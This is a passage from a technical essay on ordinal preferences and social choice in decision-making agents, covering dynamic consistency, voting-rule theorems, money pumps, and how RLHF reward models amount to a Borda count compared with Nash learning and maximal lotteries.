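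Weng gives an example of the same problem for the median, with three ranks. One policy has a median of the top rank, and another has a median of the middle rank. He then adds an earlier step that half the time sends the agent to a different state, where most outcomes have the lowest rank. The first policy's median drops to the lowest rank, while the second's stays at the middle rank.

If the agent pools the outcomes along a path, a reversal can occur without a chance event. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first five steps of an endless path make up 41 percent of the discounted total. If all five are Good, they have nearly the same effect as the 40 percent chance of Good above. Suppose the agent then chooses between two continuations. In the first, 60 percent of the discounted outcomes are Great and the rest are Bad. In the second, all are Fine. The agent prefers the first continuation if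 it counts outcomes from the sixth step, but the second if it counts from the first step.

### Why expected utility doesn't reverse

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when it reaches a later choice, it still prefers the action that its plan prescribes. An agent that maximizes expected utility is. If u gives the utility of each outcome, the plan with X is better than the plan with Y by

[0.4 · u(Good) + 0.6 · U(X)] − [0.4 · u(Good) + 0.6 · U(Y)] = 0.6 · [U(X) − U(Y)],

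where U(X) and U(Y) are the expected utilities at the choice. The utility of Good cancels out. The difference between the plans is 0.6 times the difference at the choice, so it always has the same sign. This is the independence axiom at work. Win probability with independent runs and the median both violate the axiom, since mixing X and Y with Good reverses their order.

Standard planning methods rely on this property. They work backward from the last choices, keeping the best action at each one and discarding the others, then use the results to evaluate earlier choices. Ten choices with two actions each give 1,024 possible plans, but working backward requires evaluating only 20 actions. The method is sound if the best action at a late choice also belongs to the best overall plan. In the example, the method keeps X and discards Y at the late choice, so it never evaluates the plan that wins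 56 percent of the time.

### When a best policy still exists

Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy optimal only if no other policy does better after any history that can occur. Under this definition, the example has no optimal policy if the agent ranks plans by their medians. At the start, the agent gets the best median only by planning to choose X with probability below 5/12, but once it reaches the choice, it gets the best median only by choosing X with probability above 5/6. No policy can meet both conditions, even though comparing medians ranks all plans without cycles.

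In their own counterexample, an agent prefers to take an action as often as possible if it is certain that its first step went a particular way, and as rarely as possible otherwise. Before the first step, the best plan is never to take the action, but if the step goes that way, the agent then prefers a plan that takes it as often as possible.

As mentioned earlier, an optimal policy is guaranteed if the agent's ranking of plans is complete and transitive and mixing never reverses a preference. The proof covers tasks with finitely many observations, actions and steps, and it also works backward:

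1. At the last decision, choose the action that ranks highest after each possible history.
2. Go back one step. Each action there may lead to several histories, and each of these already has a best continuation.
3. Replace any worse continuation with the best one, one history at a time. Because mixing can't reverse a preference, no replacement makes the overall plan worse.
4. Choose the action with the highest-ranked result, and repeat until the first step.

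The agent that treats death as an unacceptable risk meets these conditions. So does an agent that ranks plans by one average and uses another only to break ties, such as one that first minimizes the chance of death and then maximizes average wellbeing. No single reward can express either goal, but working backward still finds an optimal policy.

An agent with limited memory may have no optimal policy even when these conditions hold. If it can't tell two histories apart and the best action differs between them, it can't take the best action after both. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that such an agent has an optimal policy exactly when, for every group of equally long histories that look the same to it, at least one action is best after all of them.

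A reward for single steps can also represent fewer preferences than a utility for whole paths. Suppose a guard passes two doors and should either lock both or leave both open. The reward for locking the second door must be higher than the reward for leaving it open if the guard locked the first, and lower if the guard left the first open. This is impossible if the reward depends only on the current door and action. It is possible with a utility for whole paths, or with a reward that also depends on whether the guard locked the first door.

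Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a reward for single steps exists only if the agent's ranking depends only on how often it takes each action in each situation, with some fixed weight for each step. The guard's goal does not meet this condition. One guard might toss a coin to decide whether to lock both doors or neither, while another tosses a coin to decide which one door to lock. Both guards lock each door half the time, but one always succeeds and the other always fails. Colaço Carr and colleagues present their result as a complement to *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a 2021 paper by Abel and colleagues.

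### Committing to a plan

An agent whose preferences reverse can choose a plan at the start and then follow it. Weng proves that for any starting state, some policy is best when judged by a chosen quantile, and that this policy needs neither randomness nor memory of earlier steps. He warns that a different policy may be best from another state, so the agent must follow the original policy without recalculating.

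The possibility of getting Good at the first step can still count against X when the agent in the example reaches the choice, even though the agent can no longer get Good at that step. Suppose the agent is in a contest with an opponent who makes an independent run of the plan with X, and the agent doesn't know how that run went. The opponent may have received Good even though the agent did not. At the choice, Y beats the opponent with probability 0.64 and X does so with probability 0.54, so the agent should still choose Y, as it planned. The reversal occurs only if the agent stops comparing its options with the opponent's whole plan and compares them with each other.

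A reference point has the same effect if the agent keeps it fixed. With the plan to choose Y as the reference, and ties counting as half a win, Bad is worth 0, Good 0.2, Fine 0.7 and Great 1. X is then worth 0.6 and Y is worth 0.7, both at the start and at the choice. The agent could instead recalculate the reference at the choice, where the plan can lead only to Fine. Fine would then be worth 0.5 and Great 1, so X would still be worth 0.6 but Y only 0.5. A fixed reference makes the agent dynamically consistent because it turns the problem into one of expected utility.

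### Ranking whole policies

An agent can also avoid discarding Y too early by comparing complete policies from the starting state. Evolutionary search suits this because it needs only a ranking of the candidates, not numerical scores. It runs each candidate policy several times and compares every run of one policy with every run of another. It then keeps the policies that beat the most others and varies them to produce new candidates. In the example, this search would favor the policy that chooses Y if the runs are independent.

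However, the search can't reuse information about individual choices as easily as a method that works backward, because comparing two runs doesn't show which of the many actions made one better. The agent also has to commit to the policy it finds, since comparing policies again from the choice onward would favor X.

Whole policies can beat one another in a cycle, just as single actions can. Weng describes three ways researchers have dealt with this. Some assume that no cycles occur, some use a rule such as Borda's or Copeland's, and others look for a maximal lottery over policies, which always exists under standard conditions. With a lottery, the agent draws a policy at random at the start and follows it throughout, instead of drawing a new action at each step.

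Instead of comparing policies by their wins, an agent can keep several continuations at each choice and discard only those that another continuation dominates. This is safe for any rule that respects dominance, because a continuation that dominates another still does so after both are mixed with the same outcomes. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, so the agent would keep both until it compares complete plans. Weng notes, however, that the number of surviving plans can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. He suggests searching for a smaller set that comes close to every surviving plan.

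Weng also proposes choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit the ranking. For each rank, the agent works out how far a policy's chance of reaching at least that rank falls short of the best achievable chance. It then judges the policy by its largest shortfall. In the example, the plans have these chances:

| Plan | At least Good | At least Fine | Great | Largest shortfall |
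|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose X | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Choose Y | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

If utilities run from 0 for Bad to 1 for Great, the plan with X can fall short of the plan with Y by at most 0.24, while the plan with Y can fall short by up to 0.36. Judged by the largest possible shortfall, the plan with X is better from the start. Comparing complete plans keeps the agent from discarding options too early, but it still has to choose a rule for comparing them.

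### Learning from stored outcome distributions

A learner that has to discover the process by trial can store a distribution of outcomes for each action instead of an average. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* adapts Q-learning in this way. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate toward the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The ordinal version stores a count for each rank and moves the counts toward

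one count for the rank just received + γ · (the counts of the best action in the next state),

where γ is the discount factor. In the paper's table-based experiments, each update moved the counts a tenth of the way. To choose an action, the learner converts the counts into shares and picks the action with the highest Borda score. In tasks with too many states for a table, neural networks predict the counts, with one network for each action and one output for each rank.

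Storing distributions doesn't prevent a reversal, because the learner still works step by step. When choosing between X and Y, it would judge X better and pass only X's counts back to earlier states. The paper assumes that actions have deterministic effects, which rules out the chance event in the example, but the pooled counts could still cause a reversal.

Converting counts into shares also discards the length of an episode. This does no harm in Weng's setting, where all the paths being compared have the same length. But it matters in CartPole, one of the paper's two test tasks, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for as long as possible. If every step had the same rank, a short episode and a long one would have identical shares, so the learner needs a worse rank for letting the pole fall.

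The other task was Acrobot, in which the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height. The paper compared ordinal learning with ordinary learning on the original rewards and on changed ones. The results are averages over ten runs for the table-based learners and five for the neural networks.

When the learners used tables, the ordinal learner did better than both versions of the ordinary learner on CartPole after 400 episodes, and reached the top score of 200 sooner in longer training. On Acrobot, the ordinary learner with the original rewards did better at first, but both it and the ordinal learner won about 30 percent of episodes after 10,000. When the learners used neural networks, the ordinal learner and the ordinary learner with the original rewards both scored close to 150 on CartPole after 160 episodes, while the ordinary learner with the changed rewards scored below 100. After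 1,000 episodes, all three did about equally well on CartPole, but on Acrobot the ordinary learner with the changed rewards won only about 60 percent of episodes, while the other two won almost all of them.

For 1,000 episodes with neural networks, ordinal learning took about twice as long as standard learning on Acrobot (47,756 seconds versus 23,310) but hardly any longer on CartPole.

The paper concludes that ordinal learning is especially useful when nobody has carefully designed the rewards. Its experiments support this only in part, because they changed the rewards by subtracting the lowest reward from each one and dividing the result by 100. This preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, and Weng shows that such a change doesn't affect which policy is best if all paths have the same length. Here episodes could end early, so moving the zero point may have altered the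 goal, and the much smaller rewards may have slowed the neural networks' learning. The results show that ordinal learning is unaffected by a poor choice of scale, but the experiments didn't test how it compares with ordinary learning when the designer ranks the outcomes correctly and misjudges the gaps between them.

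## Checking the choices for consistency

Suppose a patient can choose only between Risky and Mild. With two options, a Borda score is a pairwise win probability, so Borda's rule picks Risky, by 0.51 to 0.49. The doctor then mentions that the patient could also go untreated. This third option, None, is always worse than Mild, but adding it raises Mild's score to 0.745 and leaves Risky's at 0.51, so Borda's rule now picks Mild.

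The choice switches because Mild is certain to beat None. An expected-utility maximizer with fixed utilities would not switch, because each action's expected utility depends only on its own outcomes.

We can ask for three kinds of consistency:

- Stability when options change: adding or removing an option that the agent doesn't choose should not affect its choice.
- Agreement when evidence is merged: if two bodies of evidence each favor the same action, the two together should favor it too. The mathematician H. Peyton Young called this "consistency", and others call it reinforcement or population-consistency.
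- Condorcet consistency: if one action beats every other in pairwise comparison, the agent should choose it.

### When the options change

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" refers to two different conditions, as Brandl and colleagues point out. One concerns the set of available options. If the agent picks an action from a large set, it should also pick that action from any smaller set that contains it. Borda's rule violates this condition because it picks Mild from all three treatments but Risky when only Mild and Risky are available. It also violates the companion condition that an action chosen from each of two sets should be chosen from their union, because it picks Risky over Mild and over None, but not from all three.

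Kenneth Arrow's condition keeps the options fixed and varies the ballots. It requires the group's order of two options to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. On the hundred ballots for the treatments, Mild has 149 Borda points and Risky has 102. If the 49 voters who rank Mild, None, Risky moved None to last place, Risky would gain 49 points and win by 151 to 149, even though no voter had changed how they rank Risky against Mild.

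Copeland's rule is unstable too. Among the three dice, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three tie. Without C, A is the only winner. Removing C also changes the maximal lottery from a one-third chance of each die to A for certain. Brandl and colleagues show that maximal lotteries still satisfy a condition called agenda-consistency, which compares whole lotteries. A lottery chosen from a large set must remain a choice from a smaller one only if the smaller set contains every option that has a chance of being picked. The lottery over three dice gives C a one-third chance, so the condition doesn't apply when C is removed.

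### Duplicate options

Suppose Risky cured 64 percent of patients and killed 36 percent. Borda's rule would pick Mild, by 0.68 to 0.64. Now suppose a second company sells Risky under another name. Each version beats the other half the time, so both score (0.5 + 0.64 + 0.64)/3, or 0.593. Mild's score falls to (0.36 + 0.36 + 1)/3, or 0.573, because it is compared with the same drug twice. Borda's rule switches to Risky, although patients have no new treatment to choose from.

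A duplicate can also change the Copeland winner. If we add a copy of die A, C beats both versions of A and becomes the only winner. Dudík and colleagues give a similar example and consider this a major drawback, since a learner may have to choose from a large class of policies, many of them identical. The maximal lottery divides A's one-third probability between the two copies.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under idealized conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores. The model's rewards can therefore depend on how many paraphrases of an answer are among the responses, and such near-duplicates are common in language-model training.

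In voting theory, options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Cloning-consistency requires that adding clones of one option leave the probabilities of all other options unchanged. Composition-consistency also requires the clones to divide their combined probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. If A and B would each get 1/2, and two versions of B would get 2/3 and 1/3 without A, those versions should get 1/3 and 1/6 alongside A.

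Two independently drawn copies of Risky are not clones in this sense, because one may cure the patient while the other kills the patient, and Mild then ranks between them. But both copies have the same win probabilities against every other treatment. Maximal lotteries depend only on those probabilities, so they handle both kinds of duplicate.

### Cycles and money pumps

An agent whose preferences form a cycle can be exploited by what philosophers call a money pump, a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together lose the agent money. Suppose the agent owns die B, and a trader offers to replace it with A for one cent. A beats B five times in nine, and the agent cares about a cent only as a tie-breaker, so it accepts. It then pays a cent to replace A with C, and another to replace C with B. It now has its original die and three cents less.

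An agent that uses Borda's rule, Copeland's rule or maximal lotteries makes these trades, because each of these methods picks the pairwise winner when there are only two options. Ranking by expected utility or quantiles never leads to these trades, because those rankings contain no cycles.

A standard reply is that the agent should look ahead. If refusing a trade ends the offers, the agent can see that replacing A with C would lead it to buy back B, which is worse than A. It therefore pays one cent to swap B for A, which it prefers, and then stops trading.

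However, this doesn't help if the trader makes three offers whatever the agent does, each time offering the die that beats the current one. The agent knows that it will accept the last offer. If it holds A at the second offer, it will therefore end up with B if it accepts and C if it refuses. B beats C, so it accepts. The same two outcomes follow from accepting or refusing the first offer, so the agent accepts that too. It pays all three cents even though it foresees the whole sequence.

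An agent can also protect itself by committing to a plan or by refusing to buy back anything it has given up. Or it can treat the trades as a single choice among three dice, draw one by the maximal lottery and keep it. These remedies require the agent to remember earlier offers. Another reply is that few agents meet such a trader, but this is less reassuring if anyone can make the agent offers as often as they like.

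### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. It assumes a finite number of voters, who may rank the options in any order, and a group ranking that is complete and transitive. If the rule also ranks one option above another whenever every voter does, and satisfies Arrow's independence condition, then one voter is a dictator, whose preferences the group ranking always follows.

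To see why, call a group of voters decisive if the rule ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the group does. All the voters together are decisive. Take any decisive group of at least two voters, split it into two parts, and suppose the voters rank three options as follows:

- The first part ranks them x, y, z.
- The second part ranks them y, z, x.
- Everyone else ranks them z, x, y.

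Both parts of the decisive group rank y above z, so the rule does too. If the rule also ranks y above x, the second part has prevailed against everyone else. If not, x is at least level with y and therefore above z, so the first part has prevailed against everyone else. By the independence condition, the part that prevailed would do so on that pair however the voters ranked the other options. A similar argument shows that it prevails on every pair, so this smaller group is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive voter.

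If chance outcomes are treated as voters, a dictator is one possible state of the world that settles every choice, however unlikely that state is. A reasonable rule must therefore violate another condition. Pairwise win probabilities satisfy independence but can form cycles, which Borda scores never do, although they violate independence. Expected utility avoids the theorem by using strength of preference, which ballots don't contain.

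Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from responding to strength of preference. His weaker version lets the rule's ranking of two options also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies both this version and several conditions that most voting rules meet.

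By this standard, Borda's switch from Risky to Mild is acceptable, since 49 of the hundred ballots rank None between them. But None is on the ballots only because the doctor mentioned it, which has nothing to do with how much the patient fears death.

### Which rules respect merged evidence

In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, Young and Levenglick (1977) call a rule for choosing winners consistent if, whenever two separate groups of voters have any winners in common, the winners for the combined group are exactly those common winners. They cite Young's theorem that a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike is consistent if and only if it is a positional scoring rule, possibly with other scoring rules to break ties.

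Scoring rules are consistent because scores add up across groups. The other half of the proof is geometric. We can represent an electorate as a point whose coordinates are the numbers of voters with each possible ranking. Under a consistent rule, an option that wins in two electorates also wins when they are combined, so the points where it wins form a convex region. Flat boundaries separate the regions of different options, and each boundary corresponds to a fixed score for each ranking. Because the rule treats all options alike, the scores can depend only on an option's place in the ranking.

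Young also showed that adding two conditions leaves only Borda's rule. Faithfulness requires the rule to follow a lone voter's ranking. Cancellation requires a complete tie whenever the voters split evenly on every pair. Together, consistency and cancellation imply that the result depends only on the pairwise margins. A pure cycle, like that of the dice, must produce a tie because all its options are in the same position. Removing such cycles from the margins leaves only each option's total margin over the others, which gives the same order as its Borda score.

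Nitzan and Rubinstein, in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, replace faithfulness with monotonicity and don't require the voters' own preferences to be transitive, so their result also covers judges whose comparisons form cycles.

### Why Condorcet winners conflict with merging

Suppose six voters divide evenly among three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A rule that treats all options alike must declare a three-way tie. In a second group, two voters rank A, C, B and one ranks C, A, B, so A is the Condorcet winner. Only A wins in both groups, so a consistent rule would pick A for the combined group. But among all nine voters, C beats both A and B by five votes to four.

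Young and Levenglick prove that no rule for choosing winners among three or more options can be consistent and always pick Condorcet winners. They start with any electorate that has no Condorcet winner and add a group in which the rule's choice narrowly beats a rival that had defeated it. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) shows that some versions of maximin, which picks the candidate whose worst pairwise result is best, avoid this problem when there are three candidates and at most seven voters.

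One well-known compromise picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. As the theorem implies, this rule can also make inconsistent choices when evidence is merged.

A rule can be consistent and satisfy a Condorcet condition if it returns a whole ranking instead of a winner. Under this condition, an option can't rank directly below one that it beats, and two neighbors that tie may swap places. Young and Levenglick prove that Kemeny's rule is the only such rule that also treats all options alike. It chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences on the ballots. For the treatments, the order Risky, Mild, None agrees with 51 + 51 + 100 = 202 preferences, while Mild, None, Risky agrees with 198.

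Consistency is less demanding here because it applies only when two groups share a complete ranking. In the nine-voter example, the first group's best rankings are A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, while the second group's is A > C > B. They share no ranking, so the combined group can put C first without violating consistency.

Kemeny's rule is consistent because the numbers of agreements add up. To show that no other rule qualifies, Young and Levenglick first prove that only the margins can matter. They then settle the cases of two and three options directly. For more than three options, they again use convex regions and show that the boundaries between them must be the same as under Kemeny's rule.

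### Moulin's theorem on participation

A rule satisfies participation if no voter gets a worse result by voting than by staying home. For an agent that learns from evidence, this means a new observation never makes it replace its choice with an action that did worse in that observation. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options and enough voters, no rule that always names a single winner can both satisfy participation and always pick the Condorcet winner when one exists.

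The proof uses a test for ruling out options. Suppose P beats S by five votes and loses to no one by more than three. If the rule picked S, we could add four voters who rank S first and P second. By participation, S would still win. But P would still beat S by one vote and would now beat every other option too, so P would be the Condorcet winner. The rule therefore can't pick S.

In a group of 15 voters, three rank P, S, R, Q; three rank P, S, Q, R; five rank S, Q, R, P; and four rank Q, R, P, S. The table shows the margins before and after four more voters join with the ranking R, P, Q, S.

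| Margin | 15 voters | 19 voters |
|---|---|---|
| P over S | 5 | 9 |
| S over Q | 7 | 3 |
| S over R | 7 | 3 |
| Q over R | 9 | 5 |
| Q over P | 3 | −1 |
| R over P | 3 | 7 |

With 15 voters, the test rules out S because of P. It also rules out Q and R, because S beats each of them by seven and loses to no one by more than five. The rule must therefore pick P. R is the only option the four new voters prefer to P, so by participation the winner must now be R or P. But the test now rules out R, because Q beats R by five and loses to no one by more than three. It also rules out P, because R beats P by seven and loses to no one by more than five.

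With three candidates, there is no such contradiction. Brandt and colleagues show that in this case, among Condorcet rules whose result never changes when the whole electorate is copied, only versions of maximin satisfy participation. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) studies how the contradiction depends on the number of voters.

### How maximal lotteries avoid the conflict

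Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule without lotteries satisfies both population-consistency (respecting merged evidence) and composition-consistency (respecting clones). Among rules that may choose lotteries, they prove that exactly one satisfies both, the rule that returns the maximal lotteries.

The proof assumes that there are infinitely many possible options. It also assumes that the rule responds continuously to changes in the ballots, rarely leaves a tie between lotteries, accepts any mixture of two acceptable lotteries, and follows a unanimous vote between two options.

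If a lottery is maximal for two separate electorates, it is also maximal for the combined electorate, because its expected margin against every option is nonnegative in each electorate, and so is the sum. In the nine-voter example, the first group's maximal lottery picks each option with probability one third, and the second group's picks A for certain. The groups have no maximal lottery in common, so the combined group can pick C without violating this property.

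The converse, that a rule meeting the conditions returns only maximal lotteries, is harder to prove. Brandl and colleagues first show that the conditions force majority rule when there are two options. They then suppose that a rule meets the conditions but sometimes returns a lottery that isn't maximal. From this they construct a region of electorates in which the rule accepts an even lottery over at least two options. Some of these electorates have a Condorcet winner, which the rule must also accept. The rule would therefore leave ties throughout part of the region, which contradicts the requirement that ties be rare.

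*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* extends the theorem from fractions of an electorate to finite numbers of voters. It also shows that the theorem needs an unlimited supply of options, because with any finite supply of at least four options, other rules can satisfy both conditions. Random dictatorship respects merged evidence but violates composition-consistency. Computing the lottery from cubed margins satisfies composition-consistency but does not respect merged evidence.

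Maximal lotteries also satisfy a form of participation. Suppose a voter joins and the lottery changes. The new lottery at least breaks even against the old one in the enlarged electorate, but it could at best break even in the original electorate. The new voter accounts for the difference, so by that voter's ranking, an outcome drawn from the new lottery is at least as likely to be better than one drawn from the old lottery as it is to be worse. The voter may still get a worse outcome in a particular draw.

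### When the voters are samples

Some of these assumptions hold automatically when the voters are samples from known distributions. For example, only the share of samples with each ranking matters, not the number of samples. Brandl and colleagues describe an electorate by the fraction of voters with each ranking, which is a probability distribution over rankings.

Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle for such an agent. In an election, we can't assume that one voter's first choice is better than another voter's second choice. But the outcomes of actions lie on a common scale, so an agent can rank recovery in one state above slight improvement in another. Ranking actions by quantiles uses this information to achieve three things that aren't possible together from ballots alone: the ranking has no cycles, the order of any two actions doesn't depend on the other options, and no single state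 decides every choice.

Independent draws rule out some sets of ballots that the theorems allow. For example, if A always beats B and B always beats C, then A always beats C. An impossibility proof that relies on arbitrary ballots therefore may not apply here, though the dice show that independent draws can still produce cycles.

Merging evidence needs the most care. Suppose two hospitals test treatments X and Y, and the first treats a quarter of the patients:

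| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | always slight improvement | always no change |
| Second hospital | full recovery (51%) or death (49%) | always marked improvement |

X wins every comparison in the first hospital and 51 percent in the second. But if we pool the records and compare randomly drawn patients, Y wins 55.5 percent of the time. Many comparisons now match patients from different hospitals, and Y's patients in the second hospital always do better than X's in the first.

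Merged electorates contain no such cross-comparisons. To apply Young's theorem, an agent should calculate win probabilities within each hospital and then average them, weighted by each hospital's share of patients. X then wins about 63 percent of the time. Expected utility gives the same ranking either way, because the average of the hospital averages, weighted by the same shares, equals the overall average. Ranking by quantiles can be inconsistent even though it uses no pairwise comparisons. If X and Y have the same median in one hospital and X has the better median in the other, Y can still have the better median in the pooled records.

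### Uncertainty between moral theories

The philosopher William MacAskill has used voting theory to address how an agent should choose when it is unsure which moral theory is correct. If the theories assign comparable values to acts, the agent can maximize expected value. But if they only rank acts, it has no values to average. MacAskill proposes that the agent treat the theories as voters, weight each vote by its confidence in that theory, and combine the rankings using Borda's rule.

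Suppose an agent has 51 percent confidence in a theory that ranks three acts A, B, C and 49 percent in one that ranks them B, C, A. These are the same ballots as for Risky, Mild and None. The act most likely to be best is A, which the second theory ranks last. Borda's rule picks B, which one theory ranks first and the other ranks second.

MacAskill argues against Condorcet methods using a version of the participation problem. An agent who becomes more confident in a theory should not, as a result, switch to an act that the theory ranks lower. By Moulin's theorem, rules that always pick a Condorcet winner can violate this requirement. Borda's rule satisfies it, because extra weight on a theory adds more points to the acts it ranks higher.

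One objection to Borda's rule is that it treats the theories' rankings as if they showed how much better one act is than another. Here, it takes the presence of C as a sign that the difference between A and B is larger under the second theory than under the first. The agent therefore chooses B, even though it thinks A is more likely than not to be better and would choose A if C were not available.

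Another objection is that the Borda winner can depend on how acts are counted, as the duplicate drug shows. Giving to charity with the left hand and giving with the right could be one act or two. MacAskill answers this by giving each act a size, so that splitting an act also splits its influence and doesn't change the winner. But the agent then needs a principled way to measure size, which the theories may not provide. A maximal lottery needs no such measure, and it satisfies the weaker form of participation. However, it picks A for these two theories, and it leaves a moral decision to chance when the theories produce a cycle.

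### Which rules keep which properties

In the table, "merged ballots" means that win probabilities are calculated within each body of evidence and then combined. Kemeny's rule is judged by its top-ranked option in every column except "merged ballots". The participation entries for Copeland's and Kemeny's rules assume a fixed tie-breaking rule and at least four options.

| Rule | Stable when options change | Unaffected by duplicates | Respects merged ballots | Picks the Condorcet winner | Satisfies participation |
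|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, fixed utilities | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Quantile | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Borda | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Plurality | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Copeland | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Kemeny | no | no | yes, for whole rankings | yes | no |
| Maximal lottery | for whole lotteries | yes | yes | yes | in the weaker form |

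## Combining many people's rankings in language-model training

MacAskill chose Borda's rule deliberately, but developers of language models often apply it without meaning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The developer pools these choices, fits a reward model that scores each response, and trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. When annotators disagree, the scores determine whose preferences prevail.

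Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses in the order x, y, z, and the other 40 percent rank them y, z, x. Response x beats each of the others with probability 0.6, and y always beats z. The Borda scores are 0.6 for x, 0.7 for y and 0.2 for z. If annotators compare every pair equally often, a reward model will score y highest, even though 60 percent of them rank x first.

### How fitting a reward becomes a Borda count

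Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that response a beats response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The developer looks for the rewards that make the annotators' choices most likely. If every pair comes up equally often, this means maximizing

Σ P(a beats b) · ln σ(r(a) − r(b))

over all ordered pairs of responses. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. For response a, this gives

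Σ [P(a beats b) − σ(r(a) − r(b))] = 0,

where b runs over every other response. The fitted model can therefore be wrong about every pair, but it must predict the right total number of wins for each response. That total is proportional to the Borda score.

Ordering responses by Borda score gives the same order as ordering them by reward. If we add half a win to each response's total for a comparison with itself, the predicted total for a is the sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all responses b, including a. Every response is then compared with the same set of responses, so the total increases with r(a).

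In the example, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for y, 1.24 for x and 0 for z. The table compares the model's predictions with the annotators' choices.

| Pair | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| x beats y | 60% | 42% |
| x beats z | 60% | 78% |
| y beats z | 100% | 82% |

For x, both columns add up to 120 percent. The model gets this total right by reversing the majority's choice between x and y.

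Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies it to RLHF, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

"Hidden context" is anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. For example, suppose a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave this information out, which slightly improves its advice for most users but badly hurts those who need the grants. The hidden context can also be the instruction annotators were given. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators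 compared responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, so a reward model trained on both sets of choices combines the two aims much as a voting rule combines voters' rankings.

Small differences in how developers process the data can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair. Doing so turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, under which x wins.

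### Which pairs annotators see, and how far the model can move

If a developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same source, each response's Borda score becomes a weighted average, with more weight on opponents drawn more often. In the example, y has the highest reward only if z makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. Below that, y's certain win over z gets too little weight and x comes first, even though the annotators' opinions are the same.

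RLHF also penalizes the language model for moving away from its original behavior. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original response probabilities. If the training reaches its optimum, then

new probability ∝ original probability · e^(c · r),

where a larger c means a weaker penalty. The Borda order now determines which responses gain most relative to their original probabilities, rather than which response is most likely.

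Suppose the original model produces x 60 percent of the time, y 10 percent and z 30 percent. At c = 1, these become about 73, 16 and 11 percent. The probability of y grows by the largest factor, but x is still far more common. At c = 10, y rises to about 78 percent and x falls to about 22 percent. A small gap in reward can therefore change which response the model produces most often when the penalty is weak.

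### Nash learning and the maximal lottery

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. They then look for a policy π, meaning a probability for each response to each prompt, that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

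This is the game that defines a maximal lottery, with responses as the actions. In the 60/40 example, the solution always produces x, the Condorcet winner.

The two methods also differ when preferences form a cycle. In an example by Munos and colleagues, each of three types of people has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first type prefers the second response to the first, the second type prefers the first to the third, and the third type prefers the third to the second. If the types make up 32, 34 and 34 percent of the population, RLHF without a penalty always picks the first response. If the shares are 35, 32.5 and 32.5 percent, it always picks the second. Nash learning picks the three responses with probabilities of 34, 34 and 32 percent in the first case and 32.5, 32.5 and 35 percent in the second, so a small change in the population has only a small effect.

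A preference model also depends less on which responses the developer samples. A reward model gives each response a score that depends on the other responses in its training data, whereas a preference model takes both responses as input and estimates the probability that one beats the other. With enough data on each pair, that estimate doesn't depend on how often the pair appears.

Nash learning requires more computation because the preference model has to process two responses at once and each training step needs a second response from an opponent. Many methods for solving such games also find the solution only as an average of all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a large language model. Munos and colleagues avoid storing these copies with Nash-MD, an algorithm whose opponent is a mixture of the current model and the original one. They prove that the latest policy converges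 to the solution of the game with a penalty, but the proof applies only when the algorithm can set each response's probability separately. They tested neural-network versions on text summarization.

Maximal lotteries also handle exact duplicates but not all near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a response almost identical to an existing one can still change the lottery, however similar the two are.

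### Distortion

The choice between x and y might be easier if we knew how much each annotator cared. Distortion measures how much average utility a rule can lose without this information. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any option could give to the average utility of what the rule chooses. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the highest possible average utility.

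Suppose 51 percent of people get a utility of about 0.5 from each of options a and b but slightly prefer a, while the other 49 percent get 0 from a and 1 from b. The average utility is about 0.51 · 0.5 = 0.255 for a and 0.255 + 0.49 = 0.745 for b. Majority rule picks a, even though b's average utility is about 2.9 times as high.

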